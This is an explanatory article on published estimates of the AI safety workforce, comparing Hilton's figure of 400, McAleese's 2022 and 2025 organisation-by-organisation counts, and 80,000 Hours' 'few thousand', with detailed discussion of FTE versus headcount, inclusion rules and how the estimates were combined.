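# How many people work on AI safety: the published estimates and what they count

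## What a count of AI safety workers measures

AI safety is work to reduce the risk of advanced AI causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Since about 2017, a few people have tried to estimate how many others do this work, and three of their figures circulate widely. Writing for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, Benjamin Hilton estimated about 400 in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (2022). Stephen McAleese estimated about 1,100 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). 80,000 Hours now writes of "a few thousand people" in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) and *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026).

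The figures measure different things, so they don't establish the severalfold growth since 2022 that they appear to show. Hilton and McAleese both estimated working time, but with different rules about whose time to count. The "few thousand" is a rough number of people, including many who work outside the organisations on McAleese's list.

### Why anyone counts

People usually count AI safety workers to decide where the next person should go. McAleese (2022) explains in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that the value of extra work in an area depends on how neglected the area is. 80,000 Hours uses the same idea in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where neglectedness means how many people or dollars already go to a problem. The first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so later ones achieve less.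 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of the workforce produces about the same amount of progress. If going from 400 workers to 800 solves one per cent of the problem, the 400 newcomers average 0.0025 per cent each. From a base of 1,100, solving another one per cent takes 1,100 newcomers, who average about 0.0009 per cent each. From a base of 3,000, the average falls to about 0.0003 per cent. A rough count is enough for this purpose, because 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness in factors of ten. Hilton, whose quicker first estimate was 300, thought the change to 400 was too small to affect anyone's decision.

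### Heads and hours

Headcount is the number of people who do the work, however much time each spends on it. Full-time equivalent (FTE) measures working time. One FTE is one person working full-time for a year, so two people working half-time for a year count as one FTE. National statistical offices use both measures for research staff, following the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which defines FTE as the hours people actually spend on research divided by the hours they would conventionally work in the same period.

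A research group of ten might have six people who work full time and only on safety, which makes 6 FTEs. Two others work half time, also only on safety, and add 1. The last two work full time but spend 30 per cent of their time on safety and the rest on medical imaging, so together they add 0.6. The group's headcount is 10, and its working time on safety is 7.6 FTEs.

Leaving out the two medical imagers would give 7 FTEs and miss some of the work, while counting all ten safety researchers as full time would overstate the effort by nearly a third. The OECD therefore asks for both headcount and FTEs. It also says that the headcount should exclude anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year on research, about 20 working days, because many tiny contributions can inflate it badly.

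Writers on AI safety tend to estimate full-time equivalents (FTEs) but call them "people". Hilton's headline figure is 400 people, though a footnote explains that he meant to estimate FTEs. McAleese's figure of 1,100 is also in FTEs, but 80,000 Hours cites it as the total number of people. The difference matters little at a small non-profit where everyone works on safety full-time, but it matters more at a university, where a professor might spend one day in five on it. If contributors spent half their time on safety on average, 1,100 FTEs would be 2,200 people.

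### Kinds of work

Most estimators divide the field into technical and non-technical work. Technical work is research on AI systems or on the theory of making them safe. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour). Non-technical work covers governance, policy, strategy, forecasting and advocacy directed at the same risks. McAleese uses "researcher" for anyone doing either kind of work, including engineers and analysts, and considers the technical total more reliable because technical research is more clearly defined.

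A single employer often has both technical and non-technical safety staff. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, appears in both of McAleese's 2025 lists, with 50 full-time equivalents in the technical list and 25 in the non-technical one.

Complementary roles are the operations, management and other support jobs that make the direct work possible. Hilton excluded them from his estimate of 400 and guessed, from limited data, that there were about 800 of them, so leaving them out cut the possible total by two thirds. The boundary of this group is vague. In the comments on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 80,000 Hours profile for which he made the estimate, Hilton himself asked whether an AI organisation's operations team works on safety.

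In counts of research personnel generally, the OECD includes an accountant who manages one research team's budget but not the company's general accounting branch. Estimates of AI safety staff are less strict. When a reader queried the entry for AI Impacts, a small research group, McAleese checked its website, found two researchers and two support staff, and left the estimate at three.

### Four quantities with one name

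At least four different quantities go by the name "people working on AI safety". An invented employer shows how far apart they can be.

The Harbour Institute for AI Safety has 60 full-time staff. Forty are researchers, and 20 handle operations, finance and events. Twenty-four of the researchers work only on safety. The other 16 spend a quarter of their time on it and the rest on copyright law and AI in schools.

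| What the estimator counts | How it works out at the institute | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of organisations labelled "AI safety" | Everyone on the payroll | 60 people |
| People whose main job is safety | The full-time safety researchers | 24 people |
| FTEs of relevant time, wherever people spend it | 24 + (16 × 0.25) | 28 FTEs |
| Relevant time plus support staff | 28 + 20 | 48 FTEs |

Even the figure in the last row is debatable. Safety takes up 70 per cent of the institute's research time, and an estimator who counted the same share of the support staff as working on safety would put 42 there.

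Suppose the director renames the organization the Harbour Institute for Technology and Society, and everyone keeps the same job. The first total drops from 60 to zero. The other three don't change, provided the estimator still finds the institute.

The main complaint about the figure of 1,100 was similar. A commenter named Ben, who works on technical safety in academia, told McAleese on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Ben noted that some employees of these organisations do other things, but he expected the figure to miss more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy and said it would leave out, for example, an "LLM (large language model) researcher" who splits the week between running models on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. That person adds nothing to the first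 quantity, may or may not belong in the second, and adds perhaps half an FTE to the third.

The published figures do not all match one of the four rows exactly. McAleese's 1,100 combines the first and third, because the list of organisations sets the outer boundary, but within many of them McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. Hilton set out to estimate the third quantity. The "few thousand" is closest to the second, because 80,000 Hours describes people who focus their work on the most important risks from AI, whoever employs them.

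Counts also differ in which risks they cover. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on AI alignment and control. That is compatible with a few thousand people working across all the major risks from AI, though readers who see the two numbers separately could easily mistake one for a correction of the other.

### No register to check against

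Official statistics exist to settle such questions for research as a whole, but AI safety has neither an official census nor an occupational category of its own. Every EU member state sends Eurostat its number of research staff, in FTEs, each year, drawing on surveys and administrative registers. In the United States, federal agencies that publish data on occupations must all sort jobs by the Standard Occupational Classification, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification 2028*.

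Even AI work in general fits official occupational categories poorly. In *Defining the AI Workforce*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Luke Koslosky (2026) points out that these categories lag behind the technology and lump different roles under one label. His colleagues Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) show how much the count depends on the definition in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*. They counted only roles that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, and estimated about 519,000 such workers in the United States. For the same country and period, CSET's earlier method, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million, more than fifty times as many.

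An inclusion rule is the test that decides whether a person, team or organisation belongs in the total. CSET could write its rule down and run it over hundreds of millions of job postings, but in AI safety the rule is partly explicit and partly left to the estimator's judgement. Hilton says the result rests on "highly subjective judgement calls".

One of those judgment calls was to leave out indirect work, meaning research on other AI risks that may also help with the existential ones. A commenter on Hilton's post thought this was a mistake because it excludes many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people in the count. 80,000 Hours normally scores only direct effort because it considers indirect effort hard to measure. It accounts for indirect effort in a separate score for how much of the problem would be solved by doubling direct effort. That score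 is lower if people outside the count are already doing most of the useful work.

The defence holds as long as the two scores are presented together. A reader who sees only "400 people" doesn't get that correction and will probably think the problem is more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours itself warns that anyone with a motive can make a problem look more pressing by how they define it. It has such a motive, since it uses the small numbers to encourage people to join the field, but its recent figure of a "few thousand" is higher than McAleese's and slightly weakens its case.

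The two estimates from 2022 show most clearly how much the counting rules differ. Hilton left out people who were still training for a career in the field, while McAleese included participants in training programmes and master's and doctoral students of AI safety. McAleese also classed "meta-level work" as non-technical research and gave the post itself, which counts researchers, as an example. Hilton said in the comments on the 80,000 Hours profile that he would not count the time he had spent writing it. Both estimates came to about 400, partly because Hilton used McAleese's list as one of three inputs.

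## Counts made organisation by organisation in 2022 and 2025

The list that Hilton borrowed came from a method McAleese calls an "organizational estimate". McAleese lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates the FTEs at each, adds a row for people who belong to none of them, sums the rows and rounds the result. The 2025 count follows the same steps with much longer lists, except that it has no row for people outside the listed organisations.

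### The 2022 count

In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and treated "AI alignment" as a synonym. The definition leaves out nearer-term problems such as the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems.

McAleese estimated the staff of each organisation from four kinds of source. The most reliable, in McAleese's ranking, was a web page on which the organisation listed its researchers, followed by asking someone who worked there, publications, and LinkedIn's employee figures. For publications, McAleese wrote programs to collect posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and papers from the sites of DeepMind and OpenAI, then counted the different authors. DeepMind tagged its own safety papers, but McAleese had to sort OpenAI's by hand.

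A count of authors includes people who helped with a single safety paper and misses staff who publish nothing. Counting from a staff page also requires much judgement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, listed 40 people on its website: eight researchers and research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. McAleese doubted that all of them worked there full time and counted 25. A critic who looked at CHAI thought that about six people there were doing alignment research.

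These are the largest rows on the technical list, with the 95 per cent range and the confidence rating that McAleese gave each of them:

| Row | Confidence | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Medium | 80 | 15–150 |
| CHAI | Medium | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | Medium | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | Medium | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | Low | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | High | 12 | 10–20 |
| 16 smaller rows | Mostly high | 105 | 54–188 |
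| Total | Medium | 277 | 99–558 |

The rows that McAleese rated "high" add up to only 86 of the 277. Most of these rows are for small groups such as Redwood Research, a non-profit whose whole staff worked on safety. The larger counts tend to be less certain.

The non-technical list has 13 rows and a total of 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203. McAleese put less work into it. The five largest entries are 10 people each, including those for OpenAI, DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind are 1 to 20, so those entries show little more than that someone at each company was doing this work.

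The two lists add up to 363. McAleese rounded 277 up to 300 and 86 up to 100, which gives the familiar total of 400, about a tenth above the actual sum. The post also says, more cautiously, that McAleese thought the right answer was about 100 to the nearest power of ten, but this is rarely quoted with the 400.

Within days, McAleese revised the list in response to readers' comments. McAleese removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers, cut Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, from 10 to 4, and added eight people at the think tank Rethink Priorities after Peter Wildeford pointed out that its AI team was missing. McAleese also raised the non-technical entries for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10. Some objections to the governance institutes on the list went further than the changes McAleese made. The published totals therefore combine one person's research with corrections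 from several readers. These corrections probably improved the totals, but they cover only organisations that commenters happened to know.

### The row for everyone else

The largest entry on the technical list is "Other", with 80 people, or 29 per cent of the total. The named groups account for the remaining 197.

An earlier version of the list had a row for the Alignment Forum and counted independent researchers separately. Thomas Kwa, a reader, objected that most of the forum's authors already worked at organisations on the list. Kwa checked eight of the year's top authors and found that the list counted four or five of them twice. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at the Alignment Research Center and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and both organisations had their own rows.

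Two days later McAleese replaced these entries with a new row. McAleese had looked up everyone who had posted on the forum in roughly the previous six months and excluded those who worked at a listed organisation. The remaining 80 or so included independent researchers, master's and doctoral students, other academics, and participants in training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

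This fixed the double counting that Kwa had noticed, but two problems remained. Some people who post on a forum may not be full-time researchers, and the row goes into a total meant to be in FTEs. If half of the 80 worked half time, the row should be 60. The row also probably left out independent researchers and doctoral students who did not post on the Alignment Forum in those six months. McAleese's range of 15 to 150 is wide enough to allow for large errors from both problems.

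The estimate of 80 authors outside the listed organisations also looks high beside another figure in the same post. In a passage on productivity, McAleese fits a curve to the forum's posting records that implies about 80 authors with one post in six months, 16 with two and 6 with three. That makes a little over 100 authors, so nearly four in five would have to work outside the listed organisations for that estimate to hold. Among the top authors Kwa checked, the share was closer to half. The gap may be real, since prolific authors are more likely to have a job in the field, but it is worth checking before anyone relies on the estimate.

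The "Other" row on the non-technical list is based on much less evidence. McAleese found about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", noted that about eight of these people were not at a listed organisation, and entered 10 as the estimate.

### How wide the range should be

McAleese's range of 99 to 558 technical researchers comes from adding up the 22 lower bounds and the 22 upper bounds. The true figure could be 558 only if every row were at the top of its range. If the errors in different rows are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel.

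The standard way to combine independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, where each error is the distance from an estimate to its bound. The upper distances are 70 for "Other", 40 for DeepMind, 30 for OpenAI, 25 each for CHAI and Anthropic, and smaller amounts for the rest. Their squares add up to 9,485, which gives a combined error of about 97. The lower distances give about 74. The technical range then becomes roughly 200 to 375 instead of 99 to 558, and the range for both lists together becomes about 290 to 470 instead of the published 140 to 761.

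The narrower range is too narrow, though, because the errors are not independent. One person made all the estimates and applied the same idea of what counts as safety research to each organisation. If that idea was too generous at CHAI, it was probably too generous at DeepMind as well. A reasonable range lies somewhere between the two, but neither accounts for organisations that McAleese didn't find. McAleese thought that some probably existed and that the true figures could therefore be higher.

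The "Other" category accounts for over half of the squared error on the upper side and more than three quarters on the lower side. A month of research on independent researchers and students would therefore have improved the 2022 estimate more than emailing every small non-profit on the list.

### The 2025 count

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, McAleese started again with a larger search. Ryan Kidd of MATS shared data on organisations, and McAleese looked for more with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI tool that searches the web and reports what it finds. When a reader worried that the staff numbers might also have come from Gemini, McAleese replied that Gemini was only for finding organisations and that the estimates came from visiting their websites.

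For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, and the organisation's publications and who was involved in them. McAleese told another reader that the final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

Many of the 2025 figures appear to be guesses. If they were exact counts, about one row in five would be a multiple of five. On the technical list, 33 of the 69 rows are, and those rows hold two thirds of all the FTEs. Other entries, such as 31 for METR and 19 for Apollo Research, both evaluation organisations, look more like counts from a staff page. Many of the errors in round guesses should cancel out over a long list. But the 2025 tables have no ranges or confidence ratings, so readers can't tell guesses from counts as they could in 2022.

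McAleese estimated that CHAI had 10 FTEs. Ben, a commenter who works there, called this a major undercount and estimated 18 for technical work alone.

The post does not define AI safety. Ben asked for a definition, and McAleese said in the comments that an organisation counted if it focused on, or made a significant contribution to, safety research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) or non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. Asked whether the count was limited to misalignment, McAleese said the technical organisations covered a range of risks, including misuse by people. These criteria are broader than the 2022 definition, which covered only existential risk.

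### Two sets of totals

The 2025 post exists in an earlier and a revised version. It was published on both the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and copies of the forum post also carry the revised figures, so the website doesn't identify the version, although people sometimes assume it does. The revision followed a reader's question about Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons and research projects. The technical list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and the reader asked whether one row counted the core team and the other volunteers. McAleese replied that the duplicate was a mistake, and the revised list has a single row of 30 FTEs.

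| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, as stated | 645 | 629 |
| Technical FTEs, adding up the rows | 649 | 629 |
| Technical FTEs at active organisations, as stated | 620 | 604 |
| Non-technical FTEs, as stated | 489 | 500 |
| Non-technical FTEs, adding up the rows | 489 | 489 |
| Active technical plus non-technical, as stated | 1,109 | 1,104 |

The total for all technical FTEs is 25 higher than the total for active organisations because it includes three entries that closed in 2024: MIRI's technical research, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sam Bowman's research group at New York University. MIRI still appears on the non-technical list, with five people in advocacy.

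The earlier technical rows add up to 649, four more than the stated total of 645. Replacing 10 and 40 with 30 lowers the sum to 629, which matches the revised total, so the same revision seems to have corrected the error of four. The revised text still gives 70 technical organisations, although removing the duplicate leaves 69, and the bottom line of the table still shows 645.

The revised text gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTEs, but the table below it lists 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. Four organisations with 11 FTEs in total must have been added to McAleese's spreadsheet but not to the printed table. They may have come from readers' comments, which had named several missing policy groups, including Good Ancestors and Pour Demain.

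These changes don't affect the headline figure, which rounds to 1,100 in both versions. The correction to Apart lowered the technical total by 16, and the new policy groups raised the non-technical total by 11. But the edits do show how easily a single row can change. Apart went from 50 FTEs to 30 in one edit, a change as large as the entire count for MATS, and the post gives no reason for choosing 30 over either of the original numbers.

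### Who is on the lists

The largest entries in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are a mixture of governments, companies and non-profits:

| Technical | FTEs | Non-technical | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | GovAI | 40 |
| METR | 31 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
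| Apart Research | 30 | CSET | 20 |
| Goodfire | 29 | Epoch AI | 20 |
| MATS | 20 | Pause AI | 20 |

Stanford's Center for AI Safety also has 20 technical FTEs. The 2022 list included no government bodies. By 2025 the UK institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation together had 135 FTEs, about an eighth of the total. All three began work after the 2022 list came out, according to McAleese's founding dates.

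University groups make up about a fifth of the technical list. Most of them consist of one professor and a few students or postdoctoral researchers, such as David Bau's interpretability group, with 12 FTEs, and He He's group at New York University, with 4. McAleese doesn't say how a doctoral student counts towards an FTE. A student who works full-time on safety research reasonably counts as one, but many of these groups also do ordinary machine learning research, and their web pages seldom show how people divide their time.

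Training programmes are even harder to convert into FTEs. MATS is listed at 20 FTEs, the London Initiative for AI Safety "and related programs" at 10, and a student team at Harvard at 5. Kwa recalled that MATS had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022 alone. A programme that takes 30 fellows for three months, twice a year, trains 60 people but adds only 15 FTEs. An estimator who sees 30 names on its web page might enter 30, 60 or 15. Fellows who come from a listed university group, or take a job at a listed non-profit a month later, could easily be counted twice.

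The list also includes companies that sell safety or security products. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, has 29 FTEs, almost as many as Google DeepMind. Four small security firms, Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI, have 15 FTEs in total. Their work includes protecting AI systems from attack, which fits the broader 2025 test better than the 2022 definition.

Two individuals, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, have their own rows in the 2025 count, with one FTE each. They are nearly all that remains of the category that supplied 80 people in 2022, although some people from that category are now counted under the training programmes, which have their own entries. Most independent researchers are no longer counted. In reply to Ben, McAleese said that an "other" row might be worth adding.

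The gap may be larger for governance. In 2025 McAleese found over 300 Google Scholar profiles with the "AI governance" tag, up from 45 in 2022, and took this as evidence of growth. About eight of the 45 were outside the listed organisations. The same share in 2025 would be more than 50 people outside them, though scholars choose the tag themselves and many may study something other than catastrophic risk.

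Researchers also now make up a smaller share of the non-technical list. Its advocacy category has 79 FTEs and includes ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Another organisation on the list supports whistleblowers. These people are trying to reduce the risks, so it makes sense to count them when measuring how neglected the problem is, but a figure that readers will quote as the number of researchers should not include them.

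### What a list of organisations can show

The main advantage of this method is that anyone can check it. A reader who knows one organisation can correct its row without disputing the rest, as Kwa, Wildeford and Ben all did. Most people also have only one main employer, which limits double counting once the list is clean.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts by topic rather than by organisation. It divides the field into research agendas, each a loose set of papers and people with similar aims or methods, and gives rough FTE figures for some of them. For example, it estimates 10 to 50 FTEs for "unlearning", the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the figures would count some people two or three times, whereas McAleese's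 rows are meant to be added.

One commenter thought that dozens of organisations were missing from the list. Small ones would not change the technical total very much, because the 38 active groups with five FTEs or fewer have only 128 FTEs between them, or about 3.4 each. Another three dozen groups of that size would add about 120 FTEs and raise the total from about 600 to a little over 700. Missing larger groups could change the total more. Ben said that many Chinese groups were absent, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list includes only one group at a Chinese institution, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

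Counts by organisation also miss people who do safety work under another label. In a comment on the forum thread *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number* (2024), McAleese suspected that safety work in universities had grown faster than the number of new organisations, and that the true total could be much higher than a projection from the 2022 count. If so, a list of organisations will miss more of the field each year, even if the estimator is equally careful each time.

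Large employers, by contrast, are easy to find, but no website shows which of their staff belong in the count. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output. Most AI companies have teams that do this to every model they release. By that standard, this one kind of work inside the companies occupies nearly as many people as McAleese's entire technical list. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90 people on that list.

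## The 80,000 Hours estimate of 400, combined from three sources

Hilton's figure of 400 is an average of three estimates, one of which he adapted from McAleese's 2022 list. This average replaced a rougher figure of 300 that he had given in August 2022 in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*.

He based the estimate of 300 only on AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety. He guessed what proportion of the staff at each organisation worked directly on existential risk from AI and added up the results, which took three or four hours. About two thirds of the 300 did technical work, and his 90% interval was 100 to 1,500.

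On 19 December 2022 Hilton raised the profile's estimate from 300 to 400 FTEs, about three quarters of them technical, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. A month later, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), he explained that he had spent about two days on the new estimate and brought in two more sources. He added a note calling the change an improved estimate "rather than a notable change in the number of researchers".

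### Whose time counts

Hilton tried to apply the same rules to all three sources. He excluded trainees, as well as machine learning engineers who build systems that safety researchers might happen to use, but he counted engineers who work directly on safety research. This rule includes someone who builds a tool for looking inside language models but usually not someone who trains the models. Hilton acknowledged that the boundary was uncertain.

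His rule against "indirect" work excluded research on other harms from AI, as well as work on different problems that could change the odds of an AI catastrophe, such as preventing war between great powers, improving how institutions make decisions, or building effective altruism, a movement many people in AI safety belong to.

The distinction comes from 80,000 Hours' general framework for comparing problems, which uses ageing as an example. Few scientists try to prevent ageing itself, but general biomedical research answers many of the questions they need answered, and 80,000 Hours thinks this indirect effort has probably produced most of the progress. Under the framework, an estimator could also count indirect effort at a discount, as long as they apply the same discount when judging how solvable the problem is.

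In the framework, direct effort comes from groups "consciously focused on the problem". Hilton used a slightly different rule, counting time spent on work that "seems related" to the existential risks. Both rules include a non-profit whose only purpose is AI safety, but only Hilton's might include a university researcher who studies why neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs and has never thought about human extinction. Such researchers are rare on a list of safety organisations, but one of Hilton's sources starts from all of academic computer science.

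### What AI Watch contains

Issa Rice started AI Watch in October 2017 and wrote the website's code. Vipul Naik funds it, and he and two other people have contributed data. Each entry in the main table is one position, with the person's name, organisation, job title and, where Rice could find them, start and end dates. The project is still active, with changes to its files as recently as January 2026, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

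Rice writes that the database has "no firm criteria for inclusion". Rice looks for people who have published something original about AI safety, which can include blog posts and substantial comments, and for people whose names keep coming up in discussions. Rice also includes office managers at safety organisations. If an organisation builds general-purpose AI or works on several global risks, Rice tries to add only the people who work on AI safety, but adds everyone if there is no way to tell who does.

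Gavin Leech found 778 names in the database in 2020, but noted that many of these people were inactive or worked on other global risks. The raw number of names is therefore much too high to use as an estimate of FTEs. Hilton's December estimate from the same database was 347.

People can also appear twice. AI Watch's instructions for contributors include searches for the usual causes. One finds people with the same surname at the same organisation, which catches someone entered as both "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray". Another finds jobs entered more than once, and a third finds people with two current positions at one organisation, often because an end date is missing. None of these searches would catch a researcher who moves to a different organisation but has no end date at the old one, so that person would look like a current employee of both.

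Rice lists individual researchers, former staff and interns among the database's gaps. A commenter on McAleese's post, jskatt, found more gaps in November 2022, a month before Hilton's new estimate. The database seemed to have no entries for Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or GovAI, which together had 26 FTEs on McAleese's list. It also had no entry for John Wentworth, who had posted more on the Alignment Forum in the previous six months than anyone else.

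Hilton knew that the database could miss people or count them twice. For the new estimate, he looked at each organisation's total staff, its staff in 2022 and its number of researchers, then judged how many FTEs were relevant. He arrived at 196 for technical work and 151 for governance and strategy. His August estimate had implied about 200 and 100, so the governance figure rose by about half in four months while the technical figure hardly changed. New entries in the database may explain some of the increase, but the estimate clearly depends a lot on how one person interprets the entries.

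### The two adapted estimates

The highest of the three inputs comes from Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), which multiplies the number of academics working on AI by the share of their work that bears on safety. Hilton changed the share to fit his own rules and made a similar estimate for academics outside computer science. He also divided the organisations in Leech's estimate into technical and governance groups. This gave 580 FTEs for technical work and 100 for governance.

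The technical figure is very sensitive to the share. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000, so each tenth of a percentage point adds roughly 84 to 103 people. Hilton's interval for this input runs from 125 to 1,848. Leech's model also fits Hilton's rules poorly, because Leech wrote the post to show how much researchers in neighbouring fields contribute to AI safety, and 80,000 Hours would call much of that contribution indirect. Hilton had to lower the share to count only direct work, with little evidence about how far to lower it.

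Hilton changed McAleese's count much less. He made what he describes as "minor changes" to how McAleese had categorised the organisations, and arrived at 267 technical FTEs and 81 in governance. McAleese's own totals were probably 272 and 86 at the time, since two small groups with five people between them joined the list only in February 2023. Hilton would have removed about ten people in total.

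Hilton removed only ten people from McAleese's whole list, a small cut for a count that excludes trainees, because McAleese's "Other" row included students and people in training programmes. Some of the doctoral students were surely doing safety research and belong in Hilton's count. But a cut of ten can't have removed many trainees, so excluding trainees probably affected this input less than Hilton's description suggests.

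### Why a geometric mean

These are the three inputs, with Hilton's 90% intervals in brackets:

| Source | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work, 196 × 580 × 267 is about 30.4 million, whose cube root is about 312. For governance, 151 × 100 × 81 is about 1.22 million, whose cube root is about 107. The sum is 419, which rounds to 400, and technical work makes up about three quarters of the total.

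The arithmetic mean would have given about 348 technical FTEs and 111 in governance, or 458 in total, which rounds to 500 to the nearest hundred. The choice of average therefore changes the headline estimate by about as much as the revision from 300 to 400 did.

The case for the geometric mean is that errors in rough estimates tend to multiply. To estimate the FTEs at an organisation, Hilton had to judge how many people work there, how many of them do relevant work and how much of their time it takes. Doubling any one of these guesses doubles the estimate. An estimate of 400 is then about as likely to be twice the true value as half of it, so 200 and 800 are about equally plausible. With an ordinary bell curve centred on 400, zero would be as plausible as 800.

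A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the number instead of adding to it. Its values are always above zero, and it has a long tail of high values. The point halfway between two numbers on this scale is their geometric mean. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates*, which explains this kind of rough calculation, uses the population of Chile as an example. One million is much too low and 100 million is much too high. Their geometric mean is 10 million, but their arithmetic mean is over 50 million because the high guess contributes almost all of it.

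*Making better estimates with scarce information* also recommends the lognormal distribution and the geometric mean, but finds that they matter only when the uncertainty is large. Hilton's inputs are uncertain enough, with upper bounds five to fifteen times their lower bounds.

The geometric mean mostly limits the influence of the 580 from Leech's model, which is still large. Without Leech, the other two sources combine to about 340. Leaving out McAleese instead would give about 460, and leaving out AI Watch would give about 480. Most of the rise from 300 to 400 therefore comes from adding Leech's model, and Leech had warned that "the output means are not to be trusted".

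Hilton's method has a small inconsistency. He calls his central figures means, but the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median because of the long upper tail, so combining means in this way could make the result slightly too high. Using the geometric midpoint of each interval instead gives 288 technical FTEs and 109 in governance, a total of 397, so the inconsistency barely affects the estimate of 400.

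### Three sources, many of the same people

Combining estimates helps most when each one is wrong for different reasons, but Hilton's three sources overlap. They all cover the best-known safety organisations, and Leech consulted AI Watch when estimating the size of the field. Hilton then adjusted all three using his own idea of what counts as direct work, so if that idea is too strict, all three figures will be too low.

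The totals from AI Watch and McAleese, 347 and 348, are so close only because two differences happen to cancel. AI Watch gives almost twice as many people in governance as McAleese and about a quarter fewer in technical work, so the similar totals are not strong confirmation of each other.

The width of the combined range depends on how much the sources overlap. If their errors always rise and fall together, the range is about 146 to 1,083. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to about 220 to 715. (Both calculations assume that the technical and governance figures err in the same direction.) Hilton's range of 200 to 1,000 lies between these two. Its upper bound is close to the one for errors that move together, but its lower bound is closer to the one for independent errors, which is harder to defend when the sources have this much in common. A lower bound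 of about 150 would have been safer.

Averaging can also undercount people when each source misses different ones. Suppose one list has 30 researchers at companies and another has 30 at universities. The average is 30, but there are 60 researchers. Hilton's sources have some of this problem, since AI Watch lacks many of the independent researchers McAleese found, and McAleese's list has few of the academics in Leech's model. Hilton hoped that his mistakes would roughly cancel out. Duplicate entries and people who have left the field push the total up, but they may not offset the missing people.

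### The 800 in complementary roles

Hilton's estimate of about 800 people in complementary roles is much weaker than his estimate of 400. For each organisation with enough data in AI Watch, he calculated the ratio of researchers to staff in 2022. He then used the average ratio to estimate the number of support staff across the whole field. The mean estimate was 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

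This interval is too wide to rule out much. The lower bound is effectively zero, which can't be right because AI Impacts alone had two support staff. The upper bound would mean between five and six support workers for every person doing direct work.

The width comes from the way a ratio turns into a number of people. With 419 people doing direct work, the number of support staff depends on what share of all staff the direct workers make up:

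| Direct workers as a share of all staff | Implied support staff |
|---|---|
| 80% | 105 |
| 50% | 419 |
| 35% | 778 |
| 15% | 2,374 |

Hilton's mean corresponds to a share of about 35 per cent. A small non-profit could easily have a share of 80 per cent and a larger one 35 per cent, and averaging the ratios gives both the same weight. AI Watch makes the problem worse because Rice added everyone where he couldn't identify the safety staff, so people who had nothing to do with safety could be mistaken for support staff to the safety staff.

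The figure also leaves out some of the jobs that 80,000 Hours calls complementary. The profile's examples include journalism and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Hilton's method covers only the staff of organisations in the database, and AI Watch deliberately excludes funders. At most, the 800 suggests that the field probably had hundreds of people in supporting jobs. Adding it to the 400 to get a workforce of 1,200 would give a false impression of precision.

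### Whether two days was enough

Hilton stopped after two days because he thought that more work would not change anyone's decisions and that the errors in the data would be hard to fix.

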